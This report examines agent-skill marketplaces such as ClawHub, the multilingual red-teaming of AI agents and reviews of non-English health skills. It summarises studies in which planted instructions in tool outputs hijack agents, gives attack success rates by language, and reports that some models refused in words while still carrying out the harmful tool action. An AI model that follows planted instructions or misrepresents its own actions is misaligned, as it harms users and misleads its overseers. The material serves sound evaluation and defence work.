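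If a skill is wrongly flagged, its author can ask for another scan and may be able to appeal. A new scan helps if the author has changed the skill or ClawHub has improved its scanners, but a model that misread a Korean sentence may well misread it again. An appeal could fix that if the person who decides it can read Korean or get a reliable translation.

ClawHub could probably already count how often moderators overturn its scanners' results in each language. When a moderator restores a hidden skill, ClawHub's moderation tool marks the skill as clean, keeps the scanners' original results and records the action in a log. However, a low count for a language might mean that nobody could read the skills, and the counts would miss harmful skills that nobody reported.

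### Whether capable models reduce the need for native speakers

Social platforms increasingly rely on software to moderate content. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, and Meta has outlined plans to replace moderators with AI systems. The case for doing the same with skills is fairly strong in some languages, because the best models seem to judge short texts in Chinese or Korean nearly as well as in English. Coverage matters too, since a model that checks every Korean skill is better than a moderator who has time to check only one in a hundred.

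The argument is weaker for languages that models read badly. Tech Policy Press's *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* argues that communities with good moderation tools get better ones while others fall further behind. Marketplaces are also least likely to have staff who would notice mistakes in the languages of the communities that fall behind.

A high rate of automation shows only how much of the work software does, so someone still has to check how well it does it. A second model might have the same weaknesses as the first and miss its mistakes, and English-speaking staff reading a translation could miss them too. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of translated posts differently from native speakers, and recommended surveying local users to help with decisions.

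A marketplace would need far fewer native speakers than a social platform, because there is far less to read. The M-SQE audit found only about 200 Korean skills across its collections. At 15 minutes each, one person could read them all in 50 hours. ClawHub's Chinese skills, which probably numbered about 9,800 in June, would take 2,450 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Authors also keep adding new skills and updating old ones. For Chinese, it would make more sense to have the model read every skill and people check a random sample, including skills the model passed.

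## Red-teaming agents in languages other than English

Scanners, model reviewers and moderators inspect a skill's text. Red-teaming an agent means running it, giving it an opportunity to do harm and recording what it does. Inspection and red-teaming can give different results. An agent may ignore a malicious Korean sentence that a scanner missed, or the tools it has on a particular computer may let it do damage with a skill that looked harmless.

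Since 2025, researchers have red-teamed agents in about 20 languages other than English. Agents often behave less safely in some of these languages than in English, but the gap ranges from large to none, depending on the model and the test. Some agents look safe only because they can't carry out the task. Researchers tested the agents with requests and planted instructions, not with third-party skills in their original languages.

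### How an agent test works

Most tests follow the same five steps, and translation can distort each of them.

1. Testers write a task, such as finding a customer's account and emailing a summary. A translation can make the task harder or change its meaning. Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, had native speakers check 2,200 translated tasks, and about 6% had lost too much meaning for the checkers to answer them confidently.
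2. They give the agent tools, usually simulated ones so that nobody gets hurt. They have to decide whether to translate the tools' names, descriptions and data, and a mismatch between task and tool can make the task impossible.
3. They introduce the danger, either as a harmful request from the user or as an instruction planted in something a tool returns, such as an email. A clumsy translation can make the threat harder to recognise or easier to ignore.
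4. Software records the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final reply. The agent may switch to English partway through, so whoever reads the record may need both languages.
5. A person or a model judges whether the agent behaved safely. A model judge may misread the language, and two people may disagree about the same record.

A planted instruction is the closest thing in these tests to a malicious skill, though an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions and not those in an email.

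*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which national AI safety institutes ran into most of these problems. In one Hindi task, an agent translated people's names into English before searching for them, and the search failed because the simulated tool needed an exact match. Another agent kept the names in Hindi and succeeded. Agents working in Telugu made the same mistake. A test that counted only completed harm could record such a failure as safe behaviour.

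### The joint exercise

Institutes and government offices from eight countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK) took part in the exercise, along with the European Commission. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had run two earlier exercises, in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, first described the exercise in July 2025, so the models are more than 16 months old. The full report came out in January 2026.

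One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. The report doesn't name the two models tested as agents. Model A was large and closed, meaning its developer had not released its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Model B was smaller and had open weights, and its developer supported only three of the nine languages: English, French and Hindi.

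Each agent attempted 156 tasks per language. According to the Kenyan team's breakdown, 93 were malicious requests, 38 were harmless requests with a planted instruction, and 25 were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle in a risky way, for example by posting a file containing a password. Most tasks came from public English benchmarks, and the Kenyan team wrote 10 new ones. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, mostly by machine at first, and native speakers checked the results.

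An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, so an agent that started the task and got stuck still failed. When a harmless task contained a planted instruction, the agent passed if the attack didn't succeed, even if the agent had just been unable to follow the instruction. On the other harmless tasks, the agent failed if it refused or couldn't use the tools. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence.

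| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 39% | 27% |
| Telugu | 33% | 14% |

The figures for Japanese and Mandarin combine the published results for each type of task, weighted by the number of tasks. The Telugu figures are the lowest rates in the report's ranges, which fit the drops from English that the Canadian team described. The report is not fully consistent, and one appendix gives Model A 60% in English.

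Model A did best in English, but Model B did best in French and had a higher pass rate in Mandarin than in English. With 156 tasks per language, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points, so Model A's results in French and Japanese are not clearly worse than in English. Its drops of 17 or more points in Korean, Mandarin and Telugu are harder to explain by chance. The Korean team also compared labels for the same tasks in English and Korean. The agent passed in English but failed in Korean in 50 cases, and the reverse happened in 9. Stricter annotators could explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it.

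The results for small groups of tasks are much less reliable. On the 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions, Model A passed all 13 in Kiswahili, 4 in English and 1 in Mandarin. A difference in safety training would not easily explain this pattern, and problems with tools or labels seem at least as likely.

### People and model judges

The pass rates are based on human annotators' judgments. The institutes also had two other models judge the same records to test how reliable such judges were. Judge C was a large, closed model, and Judge D was a smaller model whose developer claimed support only for English. The table shows how often each judge disagreed with the annotators about whether the agent had passed.

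| Language | C, fraud | C, leaks | D, fraud | D, leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 25% | 44% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 45% | 38% | 45% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 34% | 52% | 45% | 65% |

These figures come from the appendices on individual languages. The main text gives overall ranges of 15% to 36% for Judge C and 23% to 41% for Judge D, and lists Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili as the hardest languages. The Mandarin results exceed those ranges, but part of the Mandarin disagreement arose because tool errors left people unable to classify some records. The exact ranking of languages is therefore uncertain, but both judges were clearly much less reliable in some languages than in English.

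The two judges were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, they classified the request as harmless. But in Mandarin, both were stricter than people. A study that relied on such judges could report a false gap between languages or miss a real one. For instance, Judge D failed an agent on a fraud task in English but passed it on the same task in Telugu, although human annotators found that the agent did harm in both.

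### The cybersecurity tests and the exercise's limits

In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking challenges, with 10 attempts at each. They varied settings such as the prompt, the tools and the amount of text the model could process, but they did not compare languages, so the exercise doesn't show whether agents are better or worse at hacking in Farsi or Hindi.

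A faulty test can easily make an agent look weak. On one set of challenges, a keyword search found signs of a software fault, such as a missing file, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of another's. If similar faults affected only the translated version of a tool, testers might blame the language for the failures.

Seah and colleagues are cautious about their results and present the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing methods. They ran each task only once per model and language in the fraud and leakage tests. Translation quality varied between languages. Some simulated tools behaved differently from the real ones, and agents occasionally detected that they were in a simulation. Annotators also disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

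### Larger tests of agents

Other studies used more tasks or more models, and their results differ on how much language matters. Hofman and colleagues translated four agent benchmarks into 11 languages and found the largest average gap in attack success. Attacks on an agent running GPT-5 mini succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. On a test of everyday research tasks, accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.8%.

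Results for mathematics and programming barely changed, probably because most of the input was symbols or code. Skills consist mainly of prose, so they may be closer to the tasks where language made a difference. Translating the input back into English before the agent saw it reduced the attack success rate to 40.4%, which closed about half the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from meaning lost in the first translation. In one place the paper describes the attack text as unchanged, and in another as translated, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from attacks in other languages.

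In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. They wrote 108 scenarios in Portuguese and used a model to translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each model had 21 ordinary tools, and the study counted both what the model said and what it did with the tools. With other variations, this came to 194,400 trials.

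The results depended on the system prompt. When the prompt told models to refuse unethical requests, they took harmful actions more often in Hindi and Portuguese than in English. Without that instruction, the gap appeared in Hindi and Spanish, although the Hindi result was less robust. Neither prompt produced a clear gap for Mandarin. Removing the instruction raised the overall rate of harmful action from 2.76% to 13.64%, a larger change than most models showed between languages.

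Some results are also much worse than the averages. When instructed to refuse, the small model Llama 3.1 8B took harmful actions in 1.23% of English cases and 40.22% of Hindi ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, never made a substantive tool call in response to a harmful request in any of the five languages. It also completed all 110 harmless tasks in a separate check, so this result wasn't due to an inability to use the tools.

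A reviewer who read only an agent's replies would miss some harmful actions. In 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in words but took the harmful action anyway. The share was 3.19% in Spanish and 16.14% in Mandarin. A model judge assigned these labels, and people checked only 83 Portuguese cases, so the difference between Spanish and Mandarin may partly reflect the judge.

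*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general language gap. A simulated attacker pursued harmful goals over several turns in English and six other languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. The three target models didn't consistently complete more harmful tasks in languages with less training text. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference, and Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu.

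The three models did about equally well on harmless tasks in all seven languages, so a large safety gap between languages is unlikely to have been hidden by weaker general ability in some of them. The attacker's persistence may have mattered more than its language. If an attacker can keep trying until something works, a safeguard that is slightly weaker in Urdu may make little difference to the result. A malicious instruction in a skill gets fewer chances in one conversation, although the same skill may run on thousands of computers.

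### Refusal and competence

An agent that fails to carry out a harmful task in Yoruba may have refused, misunderstood the request or been unable to write the answer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a chat test in which Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. On the requests it could attempt in every language, it gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts and 35 of the 375 prompts in five other languages.

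In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied this problem in agents by giving ten models 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help with the request. The agent could refuse to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. The table shows how often the agents opened the page and how often they then gave a harmful answer.

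| Models and measure | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models: opened the page | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Four small open models: then gave harmful help | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |
| Two mid-sized open models: opened the page | 33.1% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| Two mid-sized open models: then gave harmful help | 56.0% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
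| Four closed models: opened the page | 39.1% | 43.7% | 70.9% |
| Four closed models: then gave harmful help | 46.5% | 67.2% | 60.7% |

The small models gave fewer harmful answers in Igbo and Lao than in English because they were less competent in those languages, not because they were more cautious. In the four languages with less training text, refusals stayed at about 25% of answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The models correctly summarised the goal of a harmful request 99.2% of the time in English, but only between 10% and 48% of the time in those four languages.

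The closed models understood the requests much better, and they helped with harmful ones more often in other languages than in English. In Igbo, they opened pages for 73.3% of harmful requests, compared with 39.1% in English, while the rate for harmless requests was around 95% in both languages. The more capable models therefore varied by language in how often they refused, while the small models varied in both refusals and competence.

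Results from the two sets of models also suggest that a safety gap can grow as an agent gets better at a language, if its safeguards don't improve as quickly. The Canadian team in the joint exercise expected this to happen in Farsi. Model B did better on the leakage tasks in Farsi than in English, apparently because it had more trouble following planted instructions in Farsi. In Telugu, 36% of Model A's fraud tasks ended with the harm partly done, compared with 14% in English. An agent that was better at using Telugu tools might complete some of those tasks.

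This evidence has its own weaknesses. A model sorted the answers into refusals and failures, and no native speakers checked the labels in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. The closed models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are now at least a year old. Newer models may have smaller gaps between English and other languages, but English results alone can't show that.

### What the laboratories' industry body reports

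The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for major AI developers, acknowledges much of the problem in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum states that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English and, where it does, covers only a few languages with plenty of text. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and public tests of the most dangerous capabilities are especially concentrated in English.

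The Forum recommends that native speakers do the red-teaming, that tests increasingly include agents with tools, and that developers check model judges separately in each language. It also lists non-English instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs as a known way to attack agents. These recommendations fit the results of the joint exercise well. But the brief gives no figures for individual companies, so a buyer can't learn from it whether a developer has tested its model as an agent in Korean, or what the results were.

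### Skills in their original language

No published programme appears to red-team third-party skills in their original language. A search of arXiv, where researchers share papers, found no tests that run non-English skills. That search would miss unpublished work at companies and marketplaces, and studies that appeared only elsewhere or in other languages.

Some projects come close to red-teaming agents in languages other than English. *SkillTester* (2026) runs an agent on the same task with and without a skill and adds separate security tests, a method that could work in any language. Liu and colleagues used Chinese material derived from a public skill repository in their M-SQE paper, but they aimed to rate its quality. *MIPIAD* (2026) built a defence against planted instructions in English and Bangla and described such attacks in several languages as "still underexplored".

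*SkillAudit* (2026) also tests skills by running them, but it first scans their files to decide which ones need a security test. If the scan finds no risk, the agent never runs the skill under attack conditions. A scan that caught 8 of 10 harmful English skills but only 4 of 10 Korean ones would leave 2 harmful English skills and 6 Korean ones without a security test. Running security tests on a sample of the skills that passed the scan could reveal harmful ones it missed.

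Testing the underlying model helps, because a model that follows harmful requests in Hindi is a poor basis for any agent that reads Hindi. But the same skill can behave differently in different agents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Claude Code, made by Anthropic, uses a skill's list of permitted tools to decide what the agent may do, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores the list and leaves permissions to the application. A malicious Korean skill might therefore be able to send files in one application but not in another, even with the same model.

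Skills also change the text the model works from. Nawal and colleagues found that translating only the web page did not consistently increase harmful answers, which is mildly reassuring for an English speaker who uses a Chinese skill. But when they translated the system prompt and tool descriptions, the four closed models opened pages for harmful requests 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points more often. Skill descriptions also go into the system prompt, so a set of Chinese skills could conceivably have a similar effect. A single Chinese description would probably matter much less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

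Most of these tests look for intentional harm, so they would miss a wrong dose in a well-meant Hindi skill unless the testers also checked the medical advice.

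## Skills that give health advice

ClawHub has objected to several Chinese skills that give health advice, mostly because of overconfident wording, careless handling of patient data, or code that didn't do what the author promised. In the reviews described below, it didn't check medical claims against Chinese or English clinical guidelines.

The accuracy of the advice also depends on the model that runs the skill. In recent studies, large commercial chatbots were nearly as accurate in Chinese and Arabic as in English, while small models that run on a laptop gave harmful answers much more often in Hausa.

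### What a health skill adds to an agent

Ji's *Symptom Check*, an English skill on ClawHub, is very short, with only five steps. The agent asks how long a symptom has lasted, how severe it is and where it is, then asks about other symptoms and medical history. It lists common causes with a note that this is not a diagnosis, explains when to seek immediate care and when to wait at home, and recommends seeing a professional. The skill doesn't list emergency signs, so the model has to decide how urgent a symptom is. One of the skill's sample questions is from a user whose chest feels tight during exercise. ClawHub rated the skill benign but advised users to make sure that the agent always gives guidance on emergencies such as chest pain.

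Other skills supply their own medical content. ClawHub's *小象中医体质辨识* (2026) describes a Chinese-language quiz based on traditional Chinese medicine (TCM). The agent asks nine questions, assigns the user up to three TCM patterns and recommends three to five foods from a list that comes with the skill. A mistake in that list could reach many users even if the model is good.

Many prompts also give the model a role, such as a leading doctor, but this doesn't reliably improve its answers. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, asked 11 chatbots 150 yes-or-no health questions in English and Chinese. When the prompt told them to answer as a committee of leading experts, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.5% in English and from 93.8% to 91.8% in Chinese. The expert prompt also allowed the chatbots to answer that they didn't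 know, which counted as an error, so those answers may account for part of the drop.

A skill can replace the model that gives the advice. ClawHub's *智能健康管理与评估助手* (2026) describes a Chinese health-assessment assistant that collects health data and sends it, with the whole conversation, to a model on an outside server. A user who chose an agent for its good medical answers in Chinese would then get the assessment from a different model.

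### Security, privacy and clinical correctness

Health skills need three kinds of review. A security review looks for ways the skill could damage the computer or steal passwords. A privacy review tracks where the patient's data goes and checks whether the user agreed to each transfer. A clinical review checks whether the advice is right for the people likely to receive it, which requires medical knowledge and the ability to read the skill's language.

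The marketplace agentskill.sh gave a security score of 100 out of 100 to a skill that records symptoms, assesses their severity and provides medical advice. According to agentskill.sh's *symptom* (2026), the marketplace's scanner tested the skill in 12 threat categories and found no problems. The score may be fair, but a patient could easily mistake it for a rating of the medical advice.

Privacy problems are often easier to find than medical errors. A reviewer who knows only software can miss a wrong dose, but can still compare an author's promises with the code. ClawHub's *med-chronic-disease-review* (2026) called a tool for reviewing chronic-disease records suspicious because it left in identifying details and stored data locally, though its author had promised it would do neither. The tool also sent text from scanned records to an outside service by default.

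### ClawHub's verdicts on Chinese health skills

The most worrying medical instructions are in Yixiaozhi Pro, a diagnostic assistant written in Chinese. They ban the Chinese terms for "possible", "suspected" and "further tests recommended" from diagnoses, and forbid the agent to refer users to a hospital doctor except in high-risk cases. ClawHub gave the skill a "Warn" status on 10 May, partly because it suppressed uncertainty and discouraged referrals while recommending medication (*医小智Pro诊断助手*, 2026).

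If a user reports tiredness and weight loss, a model without the skill might list several possible causes and suggest a blood test. A model using the skill would have to present a diagnosis as certain and couldn't recommend further tests. The exception for high-risk cases helps only if the model recognises the danger from the conversation.

The banned phrases are ordinary Chinese words, so ClawHub's language model almost certainly detected the problem, rather than a fixed rule. ClawHub also objected that the skill adds a link to a particular cancer-screening service whenever certain words appear, fetches an access key from a remote server, can send the user's medical history to an outside model, and has installation instructions for a different platform. We can't tell whether the medical instructions alone would have led to a warning.

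Privacy was the main concern with two other Chinese skills. In April, ClawHub rated the health-assessment assistant suspicious because it sent complete, unedited conversations to outside servers and its documentation contained an access key, although the author claimed not to store one. This skill and Yixiaozhi Pro fetch their keys from the same web domain, so the same people may be behind both. A week later, ClawHub's *AI医学报告解读助手* (2026) objected to a skill that explains medical reports and can post the results on Chinese social media. The skill's instructions didn't tell the agent to remove personal details or ask for consent before posting.

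ClawHub was more lenient towards several TCM skills. ClawHub's *TCM Diagnosis* (2026) found that a skill offering diagnoses, herbal formulas and diet advice matched its description, asked for no passwords and sent no data elsewhere. It rated the skill benign with high confidence, but suggested that users who wanted more assurance ask for an audit of its medical sources. ClawHub gave the food quiz the same rating and advised anyone relying on it for health decisions to have a qualified practitioner check the list. ClawHub's *chinese-huangdi-health-timer* (2026) passed a collection of daily TCM tips as coherent and low-risk.

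By contrast, ClawHub's *顶级名医中医辨证Skill* (2026) rated one traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) skill suspicious, with high confidence, because it did less than its description claimed. The skill was supposed to question patients, identify their TCM patterns and write prescriptions, but its script only printed two lines of text. If the script had written prescriptions, the skill would have matched its description better and might have passed, although it could have done far more harm.

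| Skill | Date in 2026 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily TCM tips | 3 March | Benign | Local tips that match the description |
| TCM Diagnosis | 8 March | Benign | Files match the description |
| TCM food quiz | 10 March | Benign | Files match the description |
| Famous-doctor TCM skill | 8 April | Suspicious | Script doesn't do what the author promises |
| Health-assessment assistant | 16 April | Suspicious | Sends out health data, exposed key |
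| Medical report reader | 22 April | Suspicious | No redaction or consent step |
| Yixiaozhi Pro | 10 May | Warn | Overconfident advice, promotion and data handling |

These skills are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of dangerous health skills ClawHub catches. Some of them may not be mainly in Chinese.

### Two verdicts on the same version

ClawHub gave two different verdicts on version 1.0.0 of a Chinese reference skill about herbs, formulas and acupuncture points. The first, on the page for *Chinese Medicine CN* by the publisher 走过, rated the skill suspicious with medium confidence. The instructions told the agent not to give specific doses, but the template for herbal formulas had a dose field, and the files listed doses and needle depths. ClawHub warned that the agent might present these details as treatment advice.

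In the second verdict, on 1 May, ClawHub's *Chinese Medicine CN* (2026) rated the skill benign. It listed the same contradiction, this time in the template for individual herbs, as a low-severity note. It called the skill safe to install from a security perspective and advised users to consult a professional before taking any herbs.

The first verdict is undated, but it was probably the earlier one, because it uses the format of ClawHub's March and April reviews. ClawHub only began automatic screening in February, so the verdict probably changed within three months. The version number was the same and the author evidently hadn't fixed the contradiction, so the reviewing model or its instructions had probably changed. Chance may also have played a part, because a model can produce different answers to the same question.

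Both verdicts are defensible. A reference work on herbs needs to mention doses, and this one also included warnings about pregnancy and liver damage. But a user who saw only the word "benign" would miss the unresolved question of whether the agent might recommend a dose.

### Comparable English skills

ClawHub has treated some English health skills in a similar way. ClawHub's *OpenClaw for Doctor* covers a skill for clinicians that tells the agent never to refuse a clinical question on the grounds that it isn't a doctor. ClawHub rated this instruction only as a notice, because the skill also told the agent to include safeguards and leave the final judgement to clinicians. It was more concerned that the skill's server could store patient cases and let outsiders read them if nobody set a password.

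ClawHub's reviewer questioned a claim that the skill *Intelligent Triage Symptom Analysis* detects at least 95% of dangerous symptoms and never misses a life-threatening condition. The author had provided no evidence for it. ClawHub rated this finding as medium severity. It rated two other findings as high severity because the skill stored symptom histories without disclosing it and ran a background process that could continue indefinitely.

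ClawHub noticed overconfident wording and paid close attention to data in both languages. These cases show no sign that it was more lenient towards Chinese skills. Yixiaozhi Pro got a stronger medical objection than OpenClaw for Doctor and deserved it, because it banned caution, while the English skill required safeguards.

### Medical answers in English, Chinese and Arabic

Studies of chatbots give some idea of how well a skill's underlying model would do in another language. Wu and colleagues tested chatbots in English and Chinese. Their questions were fairly easy for the chatbots, and the 1.5-percentage-point difference between the languages wasn't statistically significant. The questions came from an English collection and asked only for a yes or no, so the study may have missed problems with longer advice or with how Chinese patients describe their symptoms.

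Bashah, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, tested five chatbots on 130 questions about medical emergencies at the dentist's. They asked each chatbot every question in three languages, with two prompts and on seven days, for a total of 27,300 answers. The error rate was 6.5% in English, 7.1% in Chinese and 7.6% in Arabic. The gap was statistically significant, but the test treated repeated answers to the same question as independent, which probably overstated the certainty. Different people also graded each language, so differences in how strictly they graded could explain some of the gap.

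The choice of chatbot mattered as much as the language. DeepSeek-R1 made errors in 5.2% of English answers and 9.2% of Chinese ones, while ChatGPT-5.2 made errors in 7.9% of English answers and 4.7% of Chinese ones. Telling the chatbots to act as expert dental professionals and rely on published evidence made almost no difference.

*AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients* (Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots' advice on how people with diabetes should adjust their medicines while fasting. It presented 23 cases to each chatbot in both English and Arabic, repeated them two weeks later, and compared the answers with an international guideline. The advice was harmful or contradicted the guideline in 11 of 138 English answers (8.0%) and 19 of 138 Arabic answers (13.8%).

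That difference could be due to chance, and the chatbots didn't all do worse in Arabic. Gemini's rate of harmful or contradictory advice rose from 4.3% in English to 17.4% in Arabic, but ChatGPT's fell from 15.2% to 10.9%. Only 67.4% of the answers got the same accuracy score on both dates, so testing a health skill once in each language could give a misleading result.

Skills written in German may have a similar problem with drug doses. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* tested chatbots on questions about older patients with reduced kidney function, and almost all of them scored higher in English than in German.

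### Small models and low-resource languages

The gap can be much larger with small models, which people may use when they have no reliable internet connection. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi et al., 2026) tested five small models and one large commercial model in English and Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. The 12 questions were about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Some involved emergencies, such as a child with malaria who couldn't drink, and others were about whether a traditional remedy was enough.

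Two Hausa speakers scored each answer against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the large model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. One small model often answered Hausa questions in Swahili. The two models with medical training did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, and one of them ran out of time before answering most Hausa questions.

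The first scorer judged 5% of the small models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers harmful. The second often disagreed, mainly about whether garbled answers to emergency questions were harmful. After the team agreed on a rule, the Hausa figure was 25%. The study had only 128 answers, and neither scorer had medical qualifications. One question about traditional remedies used a Yoruba word in its Hausa version, which seems to have confused the models. These problems make the exact rate uncertain, but they can't plausibly explain such a large difference between the small models and the large one.

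| Study | Measure | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 11 chatbots | Wrong answers to health questions | 4.7% | Chinese 6.2% |
| Bashah and colleagues, 5 chatbots | Wrong answers about dental emergencies | 6.5% | Chinese 7.1%, Arabic 7.6% |
| Alomair and colleagues, 3 chatbots | Harmful or contradictory advice about diabetes medicines | 8.0% | Arabic 13.8% |
| Oladimeji and colleagues, 5 small models | Harmful answers | 5% | Hausa 25% to 38% |

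The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026), a larger test, found the same split between strong and weak models. It tested 14 models on 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On questions with fixed answers, average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu. The average gap between the six languages with the most text and the other three was only 1.9 to 5.5 points for the five commercial models, but 13.6 to 20.8 points for the three specialised medical models.

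Long answers had similar problems. A model judge gave a low overall score to 10% of answers in English, 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Most of the ten models in this part were open, so these rates don't describe the best commercial ones. The team compared the judge with medical experts in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, but not in Swahili or Zulu. The judge was much harsher than the experts in Japanese, so its scores in Swahili and Zulu may also be inaccurate.

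*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) also found large performance gaps in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu across nearly all of the 56 models it tested. A publisher who tested a health skill with a leading model would therefore learn little about how the skill behaves with the model on a patient's laptop.

Medical models can be less safe in English than in another language. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested six of them with conversations about medical safety, and all six did worse in English, passing 8% to 16% of the conversations, compared with 14% to 36% in Japanese. The paper attributes the low scores in both languages to weaknesses in the models' medical training.

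### When to send a patient to hospital

A model can rate the same symptoms as about equally severe in two languages and still give different advice. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with a description of a patient who had a two-week headache, blurred vision and nausea, 30 times in each of six languages. The model rated the severity at about 8 out of 10 in every language, but it recommended the emergency room between 0% and 30% of the time, depending on the language. Wong then repeated the test with an added sentence saying that the patient was in the United States.

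| Language | No location given | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

According to Wong, the model guesses the patient's country from the language and follows that country's medical customs. Two further tests support this. In English, the rate fell to 7% for a patient in Tokyo and 0% for one in Mumbai. When the model translated the Japanese description into English first, the rate rose to 37%, so poor understanding of Japanese doesn't seem to be the cause.

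Location can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rate for a patient in the United States was 40% in English and 97% in Chinese. The study covered only one model and one set of symptoms, and it had no doctors' judgements for comparison, so it can't show which answer was best.

The results matter because many skills let the model decide when to refer a patient. Symptom Check tells the agent to explain when a patient needs immediate care but doesn't tell it to ask which country the patient is in. A Hindi speaker in California might therefore get advice meant for India. Yixiaozhi Pro could be worse, since it allows the model to recommend a hospital doctor only after judging a case to be high-risk.

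### Traditional remedies

Models may answer questions about traditional Chinese medicine better in Chinese than in English. Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, drew 150 questions from ten Chinese guidelines and put them to eight models in both languages. All eight followed the guidelines more closely in Chinese. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o scored 4.07 in Chinese and 3.67 in English, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 4.01 and 3.02.

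These scores measure agreement with TCM guidelines, not whether the treatments work. Models also lost points when they gave warnings instead of specific recommendations, so some low scores may reflect sensible caution. GPT-4o included a safety warning more often in Chinese (66% of answers) than in English (46%).

The risks of herbal advice include dangerous combinations and remedies that a particular patient shouldn't take. *MTCMB* (2025), a set of tests for traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) models, notes that general safety tests focus on other subjects or on Western medicine and miss these risks. A clinical reviewer of a TCM skill would need to know the herbs and the patient's other medicines. Translating the skill into English wouldn't provide that knowledge and could add errors, because one herb name may have several meanings.

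### Which rules apply

ClawHub's content rules don't cover wrong medical advice given in good faith. The closest category in its reviews is "human-agent trust exploitation", from OWASP's list. ClawHub used it for the dose fields in Chinese Medicine CN and the accuracy claims in Intelligent Triage. Reviewers can use it to object to overconfident wording without establishing whether the advice is correct.

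National laws go further, but they weren't written for skills that anyone can upload.

- **China:** Rules on online medical care issued in 2022 forbid AI software to take a doctor's place and ban the automatic generation of prescriptions by AI. An online hospital therefore couldn't let a TCM skill write its prescriptions. The rules regulate medical institutions, so it is less clear how they apply to someone who runs a skill at home.
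- **European Union:** Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software meant to provide information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body before sale or release. The maker's stated purpose is important. A collection of wellness tips may fall outside the regulation, while a skill that promises a diagnosis is much more likely to fall under it.
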